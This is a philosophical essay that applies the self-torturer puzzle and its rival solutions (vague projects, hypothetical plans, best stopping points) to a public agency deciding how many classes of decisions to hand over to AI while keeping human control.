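Tenenbaum and Raffman do not discuss AI, so applying their theory to delegation extends it. Suppose the agency with 100 classes of decision has two vague projects: gaining what AI offers, and keeping human control of decisions that matter. Refusing a handover meets the conditions for general implication. The agency will have many chances to refuse, it will lose control if it never does, and no particular refusal is necessary. It also knows this if it has thought about where the series leads.

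The agency is therefore permitted to refuse a beneficial step. Even if a manager is right that handing over the twenty-first class would bring one unit of benefit and no noticeable loss, the agency does not have to agree. It can refuse without identifying a harm from this particular handover, because the handover belongs to a series that the agency could not accept as a whole.

The agency also must not accept every handover. If it really wants what AI offers, it must not refuse them all either. But these requirements don't set an exact limit, since stopping at 18, 20 or 23 classes could serve both projects acceptably.

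The theory also leaves open how much control is enough. Tenenbaum and Raffman describe Harry, who wants to make as much money as possible and to live with no pain at all. When he learns about the dial, he has to revise at least one of these aims, but instrumental reasoning (reasoning about means to ends) doesn't determine which. An agency that wanted every possible saving from AI and complete human control would be in the same position. It could accept less control or smaller savings, and neither choice would be irrational on this theory. Anyone who thinks the agency ought to keep people in charge needs a further argument for why control is valuable.

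As in Barry's case, this theory would give the agency no reason to refuse a supplier's offer to automate one class of decisions if the agency would never receive another such offer. Whether a pilot scheme resembles Barry's single injection or the first turn of the dial depends on what will happen next, so people who disagree about the future of AI will disagree about which it resembles.

### Stopping without a line

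On this view, the self-torturer can stop in time without a plan, just as the web surfer can stop in time to finish a memo. Tenenbaum and Raffman suppose that some brute psychological mechanism determines exactly when he stops. The mechanism does not justify stopping at that exact moment, but no such justification is necessary as long as the moment is acceptable. They allow that a plan may be prudent for someone who does not want to deliberate at every step, but she may also reconsider it, so they see nothing wrong with planning to stop at 25 and stopping at 26.

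A bright line is therefore at most one of several ways to stop in time. If one agency caps delegation at 20 classes and keeps to the cap, while another sets no cap and stops at 22, both may have been perfectly rational.

Tenenbaum's later work gives policies a larger practical role. He develops the theory in *Rational Powers in Action* (2020) and summarises it in *Precis of rational powers in action* (2023). An ideally rational agent has *practical judgment*, the capacity to pursue an open-ended goal over a long period although the goal does not dictate when to work on it. People generally have less of this capacity than they need, so they adopt "intermediate policies". A novelist might commit herself to writing 2,000 words a week, for example. A stricter policy makes it easier to ensure that the novel gets written, but it also rules out more of her other activities. If she never leaves home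 between nine and seven on Wednesdays, she gives up everything that would require her to be elsewhere during those hours.

A cap of 20 classes would be a strict intermediate policy, and an annual review of whether staff could still take the work back would be a looser one. The worse an agency's practical judgment, the stronger the case for the cap. We have some reason to expect poor judgment, because an agency has no psychological mechanism like the one that sends the web surfer back to his memo, and perhaps nobody will refuse handovers if it isn't anyone's job.

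An agency might also avoid the requirement by giving up its goal. Tenenbaum compares two cowards on a quest for the Holy Grail who find that a fearsome rabbit blocks their path. Sticker keeps the goal but never gets past the rabbit, so he fails to take the means to achieve it. Shifter decides she does not need the Grail and goes home. She violates no principle of instrumental reasoning, because people are free to abandon their goals. Tenenbaum still thinks she falls short of ideal rationality, because her cowardice limits which goals she can pursue.

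An agency could lower its ambitions for human control whenever control became expensive. It would then always have as much control as it currently wanted, so it would never fail in its project, and it could keep delegating until it reached 100 classes without breaking the requirement. On Tenenbaum's account, its fault would be like Shifter's. A written cap could at least make the change easier to see, because it would record how much control the agency wanted at the start.

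### The office near the power plant

White objects that Tenenbaum and Raffman never say how far the permission extends. He imagines a philosopher whose office is near a nuclear power plant that has begun to leak radiation. The authorities recommend leaving the area for a few weeks. She wants to live a long and healthy life and to write a decent article on practical rationality. Staying would probably shorten her life considerably, and she could leave without hurting the article because the deadline is far off and she can write at home.

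Writing her article nevertheless generally involves working at the office. She has to write at some point, but no particular session is necessary. Yet it would be absurd to conclude that she may stay at her desk.

The burning building shows that Tenenbaum and Raffman accept such exceptions, but White asks for the principle behind them and tries out a modest one. If one option would substantially advance a worthwhile project, and neither taking nor forgoing the other would make an appreciable difference to any project, then a person who knows this should take the first. On this principle the philosopher should leave her office, but it also seems that the self-torturer should go to 1,000. Each week the money would help him a good deal, and refusing it would make no appreciable difference to his pain. Tenenbaum and Raffman therefore need a limit that forbids staying near the leak but lets the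 self-torturer refuse the money.

Their description of the book suggests that perhaps a project permits someone to turn down a better option only if always taking options of that type would defeat the project. If the writer always did what she preferred, she would have no book, and if the self-torturer always took the money, he would end in agony. But the philosopher can leave whenever there is a radiation leak and still finish her article, so under this limit her project would not permit her to stay.

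This limit handles all three cases, but the result depends on how we describe the options. Always leaving when there is a leak would not ruin the article, but always doing something other than writing would. Tenenbaum and Raffman concede in a note that a full account would have to pick out the right types of action, which they call a difficult issue and leave aside. The agency would face the same difficulty. One manager might describe automating licence renewals as a single improvement to licensing, and another as one more handover. Only the second description clearly places it in a series that the agency cannot accept in full.

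White's case also makes it doubtful that an institution may refuse a step with a very large benefit. If a hospital could save several patients a week by letting an AI system decide which emergency scans doctors read first, refusing because the hospital must refuse something eventually would look much like staying near the leak. Tenenbaum's *reflective preferences* offer one way to deal with such cases. These preferences come from a higher-order aim of giving one end priority over another. He would leave an important football match to help his child, for example, because he gives his child's welfare priority. A hospital that puts patients' lives above its other aims could limit its own refusals in the same way, but it would have to set that priority itself because the theory does not supply one.

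### Can a permission guide a choice?

A related worry is that permissions are little help to someone deciding what to do. Mayr (2023), in *The action-guidingness of rational principles and the problem of our own imperfections*, gives the example of reading *War and Peace* over the summer holidays. Whenever the reader wonders whether to read more or go swimming, Tenenbaum's theory permits either. Mayr accepts that principles can leave some freedom. Someone with good reason to have a coffee may choose a cappuccino or a latte, but the reason still narrows her options. The holiday reader's goal, by contrast, does not seem to rule out swimming on any particular afternoon.

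Mayr also argues that a principle can guide people only if they can normally tell, when they act, whether they are complying with it. He discusses a passage in which Tenenbaum starts writing a book, watches too much football, adopts some policies to get himself working, and eventually finishes. Tenenbaum concludes that he was instrumentally rational throughout, because his actions added up to a decent book. Mayr finds it more natural to say that Tenenbaum was irrational at first and later corrected himself. In any case, while Tenenbaum was still watching football, he could not have known that he would end up with a decent book.

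This matters more when steps are hard to reverse. If an inspector visits the agency when it has handed over 40 classes, she wants to know whether it is going wrong while there is still time to stop it. Learning that the answer depends on what the agency does next would not help her.

Andreou (2023), in *Instrumental rationality and proceeding acceptably over time*, suggests a way to judge sooner whether someone is being irrational. She agrees with much of Tenenbaum's theory but questions whether someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. A person who has just turned on the oven may already be making a cake, even if a kitchen fire then stops her from finishing it. Similarly, a would-be author may already be frittering away her life this afternoon, even if she reforms tomorrow. If frittering away her life is incompatible with her goal, she is being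 irrational now, although nothing she completes this afternoon is irrational by itself.

The inspector could reason in the same way. She might conclude that the agency is giving away control now, without having to find a single handover that took it too far. Her evidence would be how the agency makes decisions, such as whether it has ever refused a proposal and whether anyone there has the authority to refuse one.

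Andreou also thinks Tenenbaum sets too low a standard by treating an acceptable result as good enough. Under her principle about categories, if the agency could achieve a result in a better category, it should not stop after two or three handovers merely because the result so far is tolerable.

### Are such goals vague or only graded?

Chappell (2016), in the blog post *Do we have Vague Projects?*, doubts that people have vague projects. He finds it strange to suppose that a writer wants her book to reach some vague level of sufficiency. She values any improvement in the book and any reduction in the time it takes. Her goals are *graded*, meaning that they can be achieved to a greater or lesser degree and each increase counts. She has to trade quality against time, and perhaps she can do so only roughly, but that does not make either goal vague.

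He says the same about a case from Elson's 2015 reply to Tenenbaum and Raffman, in which someone wants to stay up as late as possible and still have a restful night. This person really wants a more restful night rather than a less restful one, so losing a minute of sleep may matter even if the word "restful" still applies. Whenever a goal seems vague, Chappell proposes asking whether the vague word captures what the person fundamentally cares about. A shepherd who piles up stones to guide him in the hills cares whether he will see the pile, not whether it counts as a cairn. The one possible exception Chappell mentions is a child who longs to be inside a cloud and would accept nothing else.

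Human control does not look much like the child's cloud. The agency's staff care how often they catch mistakes and how easily they can overrule a decision, which are matters of degree. They probably do not care whether the phrase "human control" still applies to their office. They may also care whether they could keep the office open if the AI system failed. That could involve a real threshold, like the visibility of the cairn, because on the day of a failure they will either have enough trained clerks or not.

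If Chappell is right, the manager who wants to hand over the twenty-first class has failed to count the slight loss of control, which is a harm even if nobody notices it. The agency can then refuse some handovers because they would do more harm than good, which is a simpler reason than the one Tenenbaum and Raffman give. But it is no longer permitted to refuse a handover whose benefit outweighs the harm.

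Tenenbaum defends open-ended goals by arguing that a theory of instrumental rationality should not prescribe what people care about. Orthodox theory already has to allow very odd preferences, so it should also allow goals that are not fully specified. He doubts that his own goals determine whether he should read 3,182 novels and barely do his job, or read 3,181 and do it slightly better. This defence shows that vague goals are allowed, but Chappell objects that hardly anyone has them.

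For drawing a line, the disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Chappell accepts that two graded goods may have no exact rate of exchange. If this is true of savings and control, there may be several stopping points, none of them best, and the agency would still have no exact line to discover. The two views differ more clearly on Barry's case. If every increase in pain counts against the money, then at some level of pain even a single injection is probably not worth the money.

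Tenenbaum also has a reply that does not depend on vague goals. In *Rational Powers in Action III*, a blog post about the book's argument, he denies playing tricks with vague words and points out that repeated gambles create much the same puzzle. Tenenbaum and Raffman had already given an example in which each cigarette has a small, independent chance of causing cancer and does no cumulative damage, so the smoker faces the same trade-off every time. If her preferences are stable, orthodox theory seems to allow her only to smoke at every opportunity or never. Yet it seems perfectly sensible to smoke a few cigarettes and then quit to avoid too great a risk.

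The agency's choices could also have this structure. Suppose each handover brings 1 unit of benefit and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing one particular irreversible failure. After 100 handovers, the chance that the failure has happened is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. The agency might accept a risk of 1 in 1,000 but not one of nearly 1 in 10.

Expected value gives the agency no reason to stop partway, because whatever the failure would cost, no number of handovers between 0 and 100 does better than both extremes. If the failure would cost 500 units, the expected cost of each handover is at most half a unit, so the agency should accept all 100. If the failure would cost 2,000 units, the expected cost of all 100 is about 190 units, so it should accept none.

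Every quantity in this example is exact, so the puzzle cannot come from a vague word. Someone who shares Chappell's view could answer that avoiding risk is also a matter of degree, and that an agency which stops halfway has weighed the risk badly. But that answer implies that it is also a mistake to take a small risk a few times and stop before the total becomes too great, as many careful people do.

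## What if nobody drew a line at the start?

An institution may hand decisions to AI for years before anyone there thinks of setting a limit. It then has no plan to keep, like a self-torturer who took the money every week and never chose a stopping point. White designed his own solution for this case. He thinks the self-torturer should choose as if he had had a plan all along, and may go up one setting only if that step could have been part of a plan that would have been rational to adopt at the start.

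### The wrong comparison

Each week the self-torturer asks whether $10,000 is worth the tiny increase in pain since the last setting. White thinks the man goes wrong by asking only this, because his baseline moves up with him. He accepts 700 because it compares well with 699, and he accepted 699 because it compared well with 698. Someone making a plan at setting 0 considers the whole dial, so he has to ask whether all the money at 700 would be worth all the pain. According to White, defenders of the plan solution saw that planning helps but misunderstood why. They thought the earlier decision was binding. White thinks the man should instead be guided by the comparisons behind it, which he can make even if he never decided anything.

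This answers both of the puzzle's questions. A man who ends at 1,000 must at some point have chosen a setting where the extra money was not worth the extra pain, compared with an earlier setting where he could have stayed. And he can rationally refuse 301, because being better than 300 does not settle whether he should take it. The answer also satisfies non-segmentation. Planning on 800 would be sensible if he could only ever choose between 799 and 800, but irrational if he could have stopped at 300 and clearly prefers that to 800.

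White sometimes describes the right baseline as the starting point and sometimes as every setting the man has passed. In the example of the agency with 100 classes of decision, the two baselines give quite different results.

| The agency compares each new position with | It stops at |
|---|---|
| The position just before it | 100 classes |
| The starting point only | 50 classes, where total benefit and total loss are equal |
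| Every earlier position | 29 classes |

Comparing only with the starting point is too weak, since an agency that stopped at 50 would be no better off than if it had never begun. White's detailed proposal uses the stricter comparison, which he borrows provisionally from Carlson's rule for choosing a stopping point.

### An office with no recorded policy

White writes about individuals, so applying his proposal to an agency extends it. Suppose the agency has drifted to 29 classes without ever discussing a limit, and a manager proposes a thirtieth. The agency would notice no loss from this one step and has no cap to breach. But it prefers its position at 21 classes to its position at 30, so no reasonable plan made at the outset would have included the thirtieth class, and the agency should therefore refuse it.

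The agency may find this comparison hard to make because it has to reconstruct what its work was like at 21 classes, whereas the self-torturer can turn the dial back to 21 during his free trial. An office that never wrote a policy may also have kept few records. It could look at old complaint files, or ask retired staff how long it used to take to correct a bad decision. Without evidence like this, it can only compare the proposal with its current arrangement, which is the mistake White describes.

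### When the rule applies

White calls a plan of this kind *hypothetical*, since nobody need have adopted it, and generalises his proposal into the *Hypothetical-Plan Rule*. The rule forbids an agent to take a step when five conditions hold:

1. At some earlier time, she could predict her circumstances and options well enough to plan for them.
2. Some of the plans she could have made then would have been unreasonable.
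3. She knew both of these things, or should have known them.
4. Every plan still open to her that includes the step would have been unreasonable at that earlier time, while at least one plan still open that excludes it would have been reasonable.
5. Nothing relevant to her planning has since changed in a way she could not reasonably have foreseen.

These conditions explain why people rarely need to think about plans they never made. White could not have planned last week how much time to spend on email today, so the first condition fails. He could have planned last night whether to make coffee before walking the dog, but his reasons this morning are the same as they were then, so he can consider them now.

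They also help to identify the outset. When several earlier times qualify and lead to conflicting results, White gives priority to the longest period over which the first three conditions hold. For the agency, that period would begin some time after it bought its first computer, once it could see a series of handovers coming and should have realised that accepting them all would be a bad idea. Because the third condition includes what the agent *should* have known, the agency can't excuse itself by saying that the question never came up.

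### Is the rule ad hoc?

The obvious worry is that White invented his rule to get the answer he wanted. Following it also seems to involve the sunk-cost fallacy. The man at 300 has to consider money he has banked and settings he can never return to, whereas the usual advice is to consider only what will happen from now on. White replies that his rule rarely conflicts with that advice. For example, an investor about to put more money into a failed venture probably could not have reasonably planned to do so.

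He then gives a case in which looking back seems right. You promise to buy milk on the way home. It isn't urgent, so if the nearby shop happened to close early, you wouldn't have to make a long detour to the late-night market. But suppose the shop closes while you are having a beer with friends. You did nothing wrong by going to the pub, yet now you do have to make the detour. It would have been fine to plan to skip the pub and use the nearby shop, or to go to the pub and then the market. But if you had planned to go to the pub and then straight home, you would have been planning to break your promise.

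White's explanation is that you are responsible for the entire sequence and must be able to defend it as a whole. He says the same of the self-torturer. A man who moves from 399 to 400 is also moving from 0 to 400, and others can ask him to justify the entire move. They can do so even if he never intended it, because he knew from the start that some ways of proceeding would be crazy, and he knows, or should know, that he is now proceeding in one of them.

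This answers part of the charge, because people do hold one another responsible for extended courses of action. But in the milk case you still owe someone something. The self-torturer at 399 owes nobody anything, and refusing the next setting will not undo the increase from 0 to 399. We can criticise him for going that far without showing that he has a reason to stop now. In this respect a public agency is more like the promisor than the self-torturer, since it answers to people who expect it to remain able to correct its decisions. If it has made correction expensive by letting its experienced staff go, it can't cite the expense as a sufficient excuse.

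Agencies raise a different difficulty. White concludes that we cannot always treat our options as if we had just arrived on the scene, but a new director has just arrived. She did not take the first 29 steps and may have opposed them. The agency's history can bind her only if the agency itself is the agent that acted throughout. Treating the agency this way seems right when a court or a parliament holds it to account, though it leaves open how much blame she deserves.

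A different puzzle, from Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), provides some independent support. Satan offers Eve an endless series of pieces of an apple, each half the size of the one before. The whole apple is worth 1 unit to her, but she will lose 10 units if she accepts infinitely many pieces. One more piece can't turn a finite number into an infinite one, so she always does better by taking it, whatever she does about the others. But if she takes them all, she ends up 9 units worse off than if she had refused them all. Meacham describes a theory on which she should do what she would have bound herself to do at the start, if she could have. The theory permits her to stop after a finite number of pieces, even if she never made a plan or commitment.

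So White's approach is more than a patch for one odd example. Still, Meacham says such a theory is justified to the extent that it gives intuitively correct results. A critic who thinks White worked backwards from the desired answer could say the same of Meacham.

### Portmore's objections

Portmore's objection is more direct. Suppose the self-torturer is at 900 and does not care whether going to 901 would have belonged to a reasonable plan. Portmore asks why a hypothetical plan should matter to him if, as Quinn assumed, rationality only requires him to choose among his present options according to his preferences. White has to answer that the self-torturer's preferences about options he has already passed can still count. Portmore recognises that White might reject Quinn's assumption, and White probably has to.

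Portmore also objects that White permits people to break their own resolutions. If a man has resolved to stop at 50, but stopping at 51 would have been equally reasonable, White's proposal allows him to go on to 51. Similarly, an agency with a cap of 20 classes could go up to 29. This objection applies to White's proposal for the dial, which lets the man advance *if and only if* the step fits a reasonable plan. The general rule only forbids steps, so it is compatible with a further principle that prevents the agency from exceeding a cap it has adopted.

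Portmore instead proposes a duty to make a resolution once going on without one would risk passing every acceptable stopping point. The man who never planned went wrong each week that he advanced after neglecting this duty. Someone who can be relied on to stop in time does not have the duty, so Portmore does not condemn people merely for lacking a plan. An agency without a policy should therefore start by setting a limit now, whether or not it can work out what limit it should have set years ago.

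### Already past every reasonable point

An agency might discover the problem only after it has handed over 40 classes. Every plan still available would have been unreasonable at the start, so the fourth condition fails and the Hypothetical-Plan Rule doesn't settle what the agency should do. White's narrower proposal for the dial is stricter, because it forbids any advance unless some higher setting compares well with all the lower ones. No setting above 40 classes does, so the agency would have to stop at once.

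White suggests extending the general rule by asking which of the remaining plans would have been less unreasonable. Suppose someone offers you a large reward for doing a dull, pointless task on both Saturday and Sunday, and you skip Saturday. You can no longer follow the only reasonable plan, which was to do the task on both days. Planning to do it on Sunday alone would have been sillier than planning to skip both days, so you should skip Sunday too.

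The agency can use this test to rule out large further moves. Going from 40 to 49 would bring 9 units of benefit and about 16 units of loss, so a plan to stop at 49 would have been clearly worse than a plan to stop at 40. But the agency can't tell whether a plan to stop at 41 would have been worse than a plan to stop at 40. White finds the same problem with settings 998 and 999, and concludes that in such cases the original plans no longer matter, although a plan the agent could have made later might matter.

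If the agency takes 40 as its new starting point, it can go as far as 48, since it notices no loss across only eight classes. Its net result would then fall from 8 units to 1.92. The stricter proposal avoids this further loss, which is a good practical reason to prefer it for an institution that has already gone too far.

Someone at the agency may argue that it will probably hand over everything eventually, so it might as well take the savings now. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) defends using predictions about one's own behaviour to decide what to do, but not in ways that take advantage of one's own anticipated wrongdoing or imprudence. So the agency may cite its likely drift as a reason to set a strict limit, but not as an excuse to drift sooner.

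### When nobody could have foreseen the change

The fifth condition is the hardest to meet when delegating to AI. The self-torturer's dial never changes, so he can plan for the whole series in the first week. But AI may develop faster than the agency could have foreseen. A new system might do work nobody expected, or the people who used to check its results might prove impossible to replace. Either change would have been relevant to the original plan, so the rule would no longer apply, even though the second change makes further delegation look worse.

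Without the rule, the agency still has to decide about the next class, and it may return to comparing each step only with the one before. It could reset its baseline after each surprise, but frequent surprises would keep moving the baseline. Suppose for simplicity that the surprises don't change the agency's gains and losses. Resetting at 29 would allow it to reach 37, and resetting at 37 would allow it to reach 45. If it used its whole allowance each time, nine surprises would be enough to take it to 100.

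The agency could keep its original baseline by asking what plan would have been reasonable at the outset if it had known then what it knows now. That is a sensible question for a review, but it gives up White's justification for the rule. He holds the agent responsible because she could have known better at the time, and nobody can blame an agency for departing from a plan that required knowledge it could not have had.

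### Would a coarser plan survive?

White allows that a generic plan needs less foresight than a detailed one. You can plan to take a holiday next summer without knowing much about next summer. Similarly, an agency might have been able to plan that "some final decisions stay human" even when it could not have planned which systems to use, or for how many classes.

The agency may even have expected surprises that it could not describe. Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, argue that people can choose rationally in this position. For example, someone deciding whether to have a child may suspect that parenthood involves kinds of experience she cannot yet imagine. Steele and Stefánsson propose that she include a "catch-all" possibility for whatever she has failed to think of, and value it by estimating how she would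 judge it if she were more aware but otherwise the same. On this approach, an agency could reasonably have adopted a coarse plan that allowed for unknown improvements in AI. The details of an improvement would still surprise the agency, but would not necessarily undermine the plan.

Whether they did would depend on the reasons for the plan. If the agency would have left some decisions to people solely because AI systems made too many mistakes, an unexpected fall in their error rate would make the fifth condition fail. If it would have done so to keep staff who could take the work back, a more accurate system would matter much less. Steele and Stefánsson propose deferring to a future self who has become more aware, provided she has not changed in some other way that makes her a worse judge. An agency's later staff may know far more about AI but much less about the work it replaced.

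However, the coarse plan has the serious weakness that it would forbid only the last step, since an agency that has handed over 99 classes and kept one still leaves "some final decisions" to humans. To forbid any earlier step, the plan must be more specific about which decisions it protects, or at least how many.

Suppose ten of the agency's classes of decision are especially serious, such as closing a business or taking away a professional licence, and any reasonable plan would have left at least three of them to humans. The Hypothetical-Plan Rule then allows the agency to hand over any seven, in any order, because each step fits some reasonable plan that is still open, but it forbids handing over an eighth. Which three classes stay with humans depends entirely on the order in which the proposals arrive. If the agency would rather keep the power to close a business than the power to renew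 a fishing permit, it has to name that decision in advance.

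## Is there a best stopping point after all?

Tenenbaum and Raffman, like Quinn and Andreou, accept that the self-torturer may reasonably prefer each setting to the one before, so they look for something else that entitles him to stop. Defenders of orthodox theory think this concedes too much, because one of the steps is a bad bargain and he should stop just before it, or as close to it as he can judge.

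The agency with 100 classes of decision faces such a step. It gains 1 unit of benefit from each handover, but loses (2n − 1)/50 units on the nth.

| Handover | Gain | Loss | Change in net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24th | 1 | 0.94 | +0.06 |
| 25th | 1 | 0.98 | +0.02 |
| 26th | 1 | 1.02 | −0.02 |
| 27th | 1 | 1.06 | −0.06 |

The best stopping point is therefore 25 classes, with a net result of 12.5 units. The twenty-sixth handover does more harm than good, but the difference is too small for anyone to notice. The two sides dispute whether the self-torturer or a real agency must also have a best stopping point.

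### Differences that a single comparison misses

Chappell argues that there is a best stopping point in a 2011 blog post, *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, which shares its title with Quinn's article. He notes that "feels the same" can mean either that the man can't tell two settings apart or that they feel exactly alike. If setting 0 felt exactly like 1, and 1 exactly like 2, and so on up the dial, then 0 would feel exactly like 1,000. It doesn't, so some neighbouring settings must feel different even though the man can't tell them apart.

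The self-torturer may be able to detect the difference between neighbouring settings indirectly. If he can tell setting 3 from setting 1 but not from setting 2, then 1 and 2 cannot feel exactly alike. The agency can reason the same way. If it notices no loss when comparing eight classes with none, but does when comparing nine with none, the ninth handover must have done some harm. This doesn't tell the agency whether the harm was worth more than 1 unit. Joe Rachiele objected in the comments on Chappell's post that Quinn rules this method out for the self-torturer, whose increments are too small for comparison with a third setting to distinguish any two neighbours.

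An older argument avoids this objection. In *Self torture and group beneficence*, Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997) try to show where Quinn's reasoning goes wrong. As Tenenbaum and Raffman describe it, the argument changes the free trial so that the man experiences the settings many times, in different orders, and describes each pain in words such as "slightly painful" or "moderately painful". He then receives a record of how often he used each description at each setting. In Tenenbaum and Raffman's illustration, he calls one setting slightly painful 96.3% of the time and moderately painful 3.7%, and the figures for the next setting up are 96% and 4%.

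He describes settings 0 and 1,000 very differently, so the percentages must change between some neighbouring settings. Arntzenius and McCarthy conclude that he should expect more pain at the higher of two such settings, even if he feels no difference when he compares them directly. At some point the extra pain he should expect will outweigh the extra money.

The gap in the illustration is so small that, by a standard statistical calculation, the man would need more than 60,000 trials at each setting for a four-in-five chance of detecting it. An institution that makes hundreds of thousands of decisions a year could count how often people have to correct them, and might well spot a rise from 3.7% to 4%. But it would still have to show that the latest handover caused the rise, rather than a new system or a harder batch of cases, and it can't switch back and forth between 25 and 26 classes to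 check.

Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt that the record reflects what the man cares about. He may care only about how he feels now, and he may feel no difference now even if he would describe the pain differently on other occasions. This objection is fair for pain but weak for delegation, because an agency that wants to be able to correct its mistakes cares whether it actually can, and its staff may be wrong about that.

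Huemer (2018) argues in *The Self-Torturer* that an undetectable harm can outweigh a detectable benefit, so the extra pain, if it is real, could outweigh $10,000 even if it seems too small to. Chappell's post suggests that an increase in pain too slight to detect may still add up to a lot of harm if it lasts for the rest of someone's life. Another $10,000 may also do little for a man who already has several million.

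### Why some step must be a bad bargain

Chappell's averaging argument, in *Irrational Increments for the Self-Torturer* (2016), does not depend on what the man can feel. If 100 increments of pain together are not worth the money he gets for them, then the average increment is not worth its payment. If the increments are all alike, he should refuse every one. If the early ones were worth taking, perhaps because money matters more to him while he has little of it, the later ones must be worse than average, and at least the hundredth is not worth taking.

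The agency's totals fit this pattern, since its losses average 2 units per class over all 100 classes and the hundredth handover adds nearly twice that. But averages are a poor guide to where the agency should have stopped. If it knew only its totals, the first handover it could identify as a mistake in this way would be the fifty-first, because 51 is the lowest number of classes at which total losses exceed total gains. By then it would already have made twenty-five handovers in a row that each did more harm than good.

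Budolfson reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the self-torturer's case to pollution control. A little pollution benefits society more than it harms it, but as pollution builds up, each further unit does more harm relative to its benefit. Regulators aim for the level at which the harm of one more unit equals its benefit. Budolfson replaces the self-torturer's electric current with an inescapable pollutant that is slightly irritating at first and becomes excruciating as it accumulates. If economists are right to look for a best level of pollution, he sees no reason to deny that the self-torturer has a best level of current. A best level would also explain Andreou's categories, since the "fantastic" settings would be those around the peak.

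Tenenbaum and Raffman object that nothing guarantees the man will reach the balance point before the pain is so bad that he would return all the money to be rid of it, especially if the experimenters keep raising the payments. But if gains and losses add up, he must reach the balance point first, because a net result that starts by rising has to turn downwards before it can fall below zero. The agency's net result turns downwards at 25 classes and reaches zero at 50. The objection works only for someone who already denies that the value of a series is the sum of the values of its steps. Chappell's averaging argument also relies on values adding up in this way, so it is unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks rational preferences can run in a circle.

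Elson uses a model with figures chosen for simplicity in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*. Each turn of the dial earns the man money worth 5 units and increases his total pain by about a third. The tenth turn adds about 4.3 units of pain and the eleventh about 5.8, so he should stop at 10.

Elson doesn't think real preferences are this exact. He compares the puzzle to the *sorites*, the ancient paradox of the heap. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something that isn't a heap, but removing enough grains does. Most philosophers conclude that "one grain never makes the difference" is false, even though nobody can point to the grain that does.

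Tenenbaum and Raffman denied that the self-torturer's puzzle is a sorites, because he asks each week whether a bit more pain is worth the money, not whether the pain is still bearable. Elson replies that this question has borderline cases too. The answer is clearly yes at the low settings, clearly no at the high ones, and unclear in between. So "the next step is always worth it" is false in the same way as the claim about grains, and orthodox theory never implied that the man should go to 1,000.

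How precisely this fixes the best stopping point depends on one's theory of vagueness. Some philosophers think there is a precise boundary that nobody can know. Others think nothing settles where the boundary lies, in this case perhaps because the man's preferences aren't definite enough. If the second group is right, no setting in the borderline zone is definitely better than another, and Elson advises picking one. So even an orthodox theorist may end up with a range of stopping points.

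Elson admits to leaving out the hardest feature of Quinn's case, which is that the man can't perceive each increase in pain. If he really can't, Elson finds it hard to see what could justify refusing $10,000, since pain is bad only because it feels bad. Elson's model fits increases that are small but noticeable, and Tenenbaum and Raffman agree that the puzzle arises for those too.

He also distinguishes two cases in which someone has already gone too far. The shepherd building a cairn may as well give up once it is too late to collect enough stones, because half a cairn is no use to him. The self-torturer should still stop, because each further setting makes his life worse. An agency could be in either position. If it only wanted enough trained clerks to run the office during a system failure, and it has already lost them, the next handover does no further harm. If it wants mistakes to be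 rare and easy to correct, the next handover does more damage than the last. A manager who says it is too late to worry about human control is assuming that nothing more can be lost by delegating further.

### The smoker whose risk never changes

In both the agency example and Elson's model, the best stopping point lies in the middle because later steps do more harm than earlier ones. Tenenbaum and Raffman's smoker is a harder case. Every cigarette carries the same small risk and gives the same pleasure, so no number stands out as the place to stop. If smoking instead damaged her lungs cumulatively, she could reasonably decide that the harm outweighs the pleasure after a certain number of cigarettes.

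Tenenbaum and Raffman think orthodox theory is too strict in forbidding a smoker to have a few cigarettes and then quit, and too strict in other cases as well. On that theory, a parent could skip her child's car seat for one short trip only if she would skip it on every similar trip. A driver who is late for a meeting could go slightly over the speed limit only if he would always do so when late.

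Chappell accepts a verdict of this kind in *Self-Torturers without Diminishing Marginal Value* (2016). He replaces the money with a short burst of euphoria that is equally good every time, and each turn of the dial adds the same amount of lifelong pain. Since 1,000 turns would be terrible, he concludes that even the first is irrational. A reader objected that no pleasure keeps its value indefinitely, so Chappell offered a version in which each turn relieves that day's migraine. "Not even once" is easy to accept about the car seat but harder to accept about a single cigarette.

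A defender of orthodox theory could add that some real cigarettes are more enjoyable than others. One at a friend's wedding may be worth a risk that one at a bus stop is not, so a person who smokes only a few may be choosing those she will enjoy most. This doesn't answer Tenenbaum and Raffman, who stipulate that the pleasure is constant. But it gives some reason to distrust our reaction to their smoker, since we may be thinking of ordinary smokers when we call her sensible.

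The same point affects what kind of rule an agency needs. Suppose each handover carries the same risk, with an expected loss of 2 units, but the benefits vary from class to class. Orthodox theory then recommends handing over every class whose benefit exceeds 2 units and keeping the rest. The agency would judge each class separately, and a cap of twenty would be at best a rough substitute. On Tenenbaum and Raffman's view, the agency could also stop at twenty simply because it doesn't want the total risk to grow.

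### An offer made only once

Orthodox theory has to reject non-segmentation, so if the twenty-sixth handover is a bad bargain within the series, it is also bad as a single offer. Budolfson sympathises with the orthodox view but describes a case that makes this hard to accept. A technician sets someone's dial to exactly the best setting for her, tells her so, and offers her $10,000 to turn it up once, with no further offers to come. By her own values, the extra pain slightly outweighs the money. It still seems reasonable to accept, because she appears to get a significant gain for an insignificant loss.

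Budolfson considers a principle that would support her, namely that it is rational to prefer an option that is significantly better in one respect and not significantly worse in any other. He notes that many people will object that someone who followed this principle at every step would end up in agony. He also sketches a compromise. Perfectly consistent preferences would serve people's aims best if they had unlimited time and attention. Because real people don't, they may sometimes do better with preferences that are not fully consistent.

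Suppose a supplier offers to automate a twenty-sixth class for the agency and will then leave the business for good. Refusing in order to save 0.02 units sounds fussy, but orthodox theory also implies that the choice hardly matters. A better test is an offer made at 80 classes, when one more handover would bring 1 unit of benefit and 3.22 units of loss, and the agency still wouldn't notice the loss. If it followed Budolfson's principle, it would accept this plainly bad offer because it couldn't detect the loss. Since an institution can lose something without noticing, the orthodox verdict on single offers is easier to defend for institutions than for Barry and his injection.

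### Better, but not what he ought to do

Portmore grants Quinn that the self-torturer always prefers the result of going up one setting, but denies that the man always ought to go up. He supports this with an example about belief. Suppose that taking a daily multivitamin does make people live longer, and that someone would benefit from believing this. If she could come to believe it only by mistaking a correlation for a cause, she ought not to form the belief, however useful it would be.

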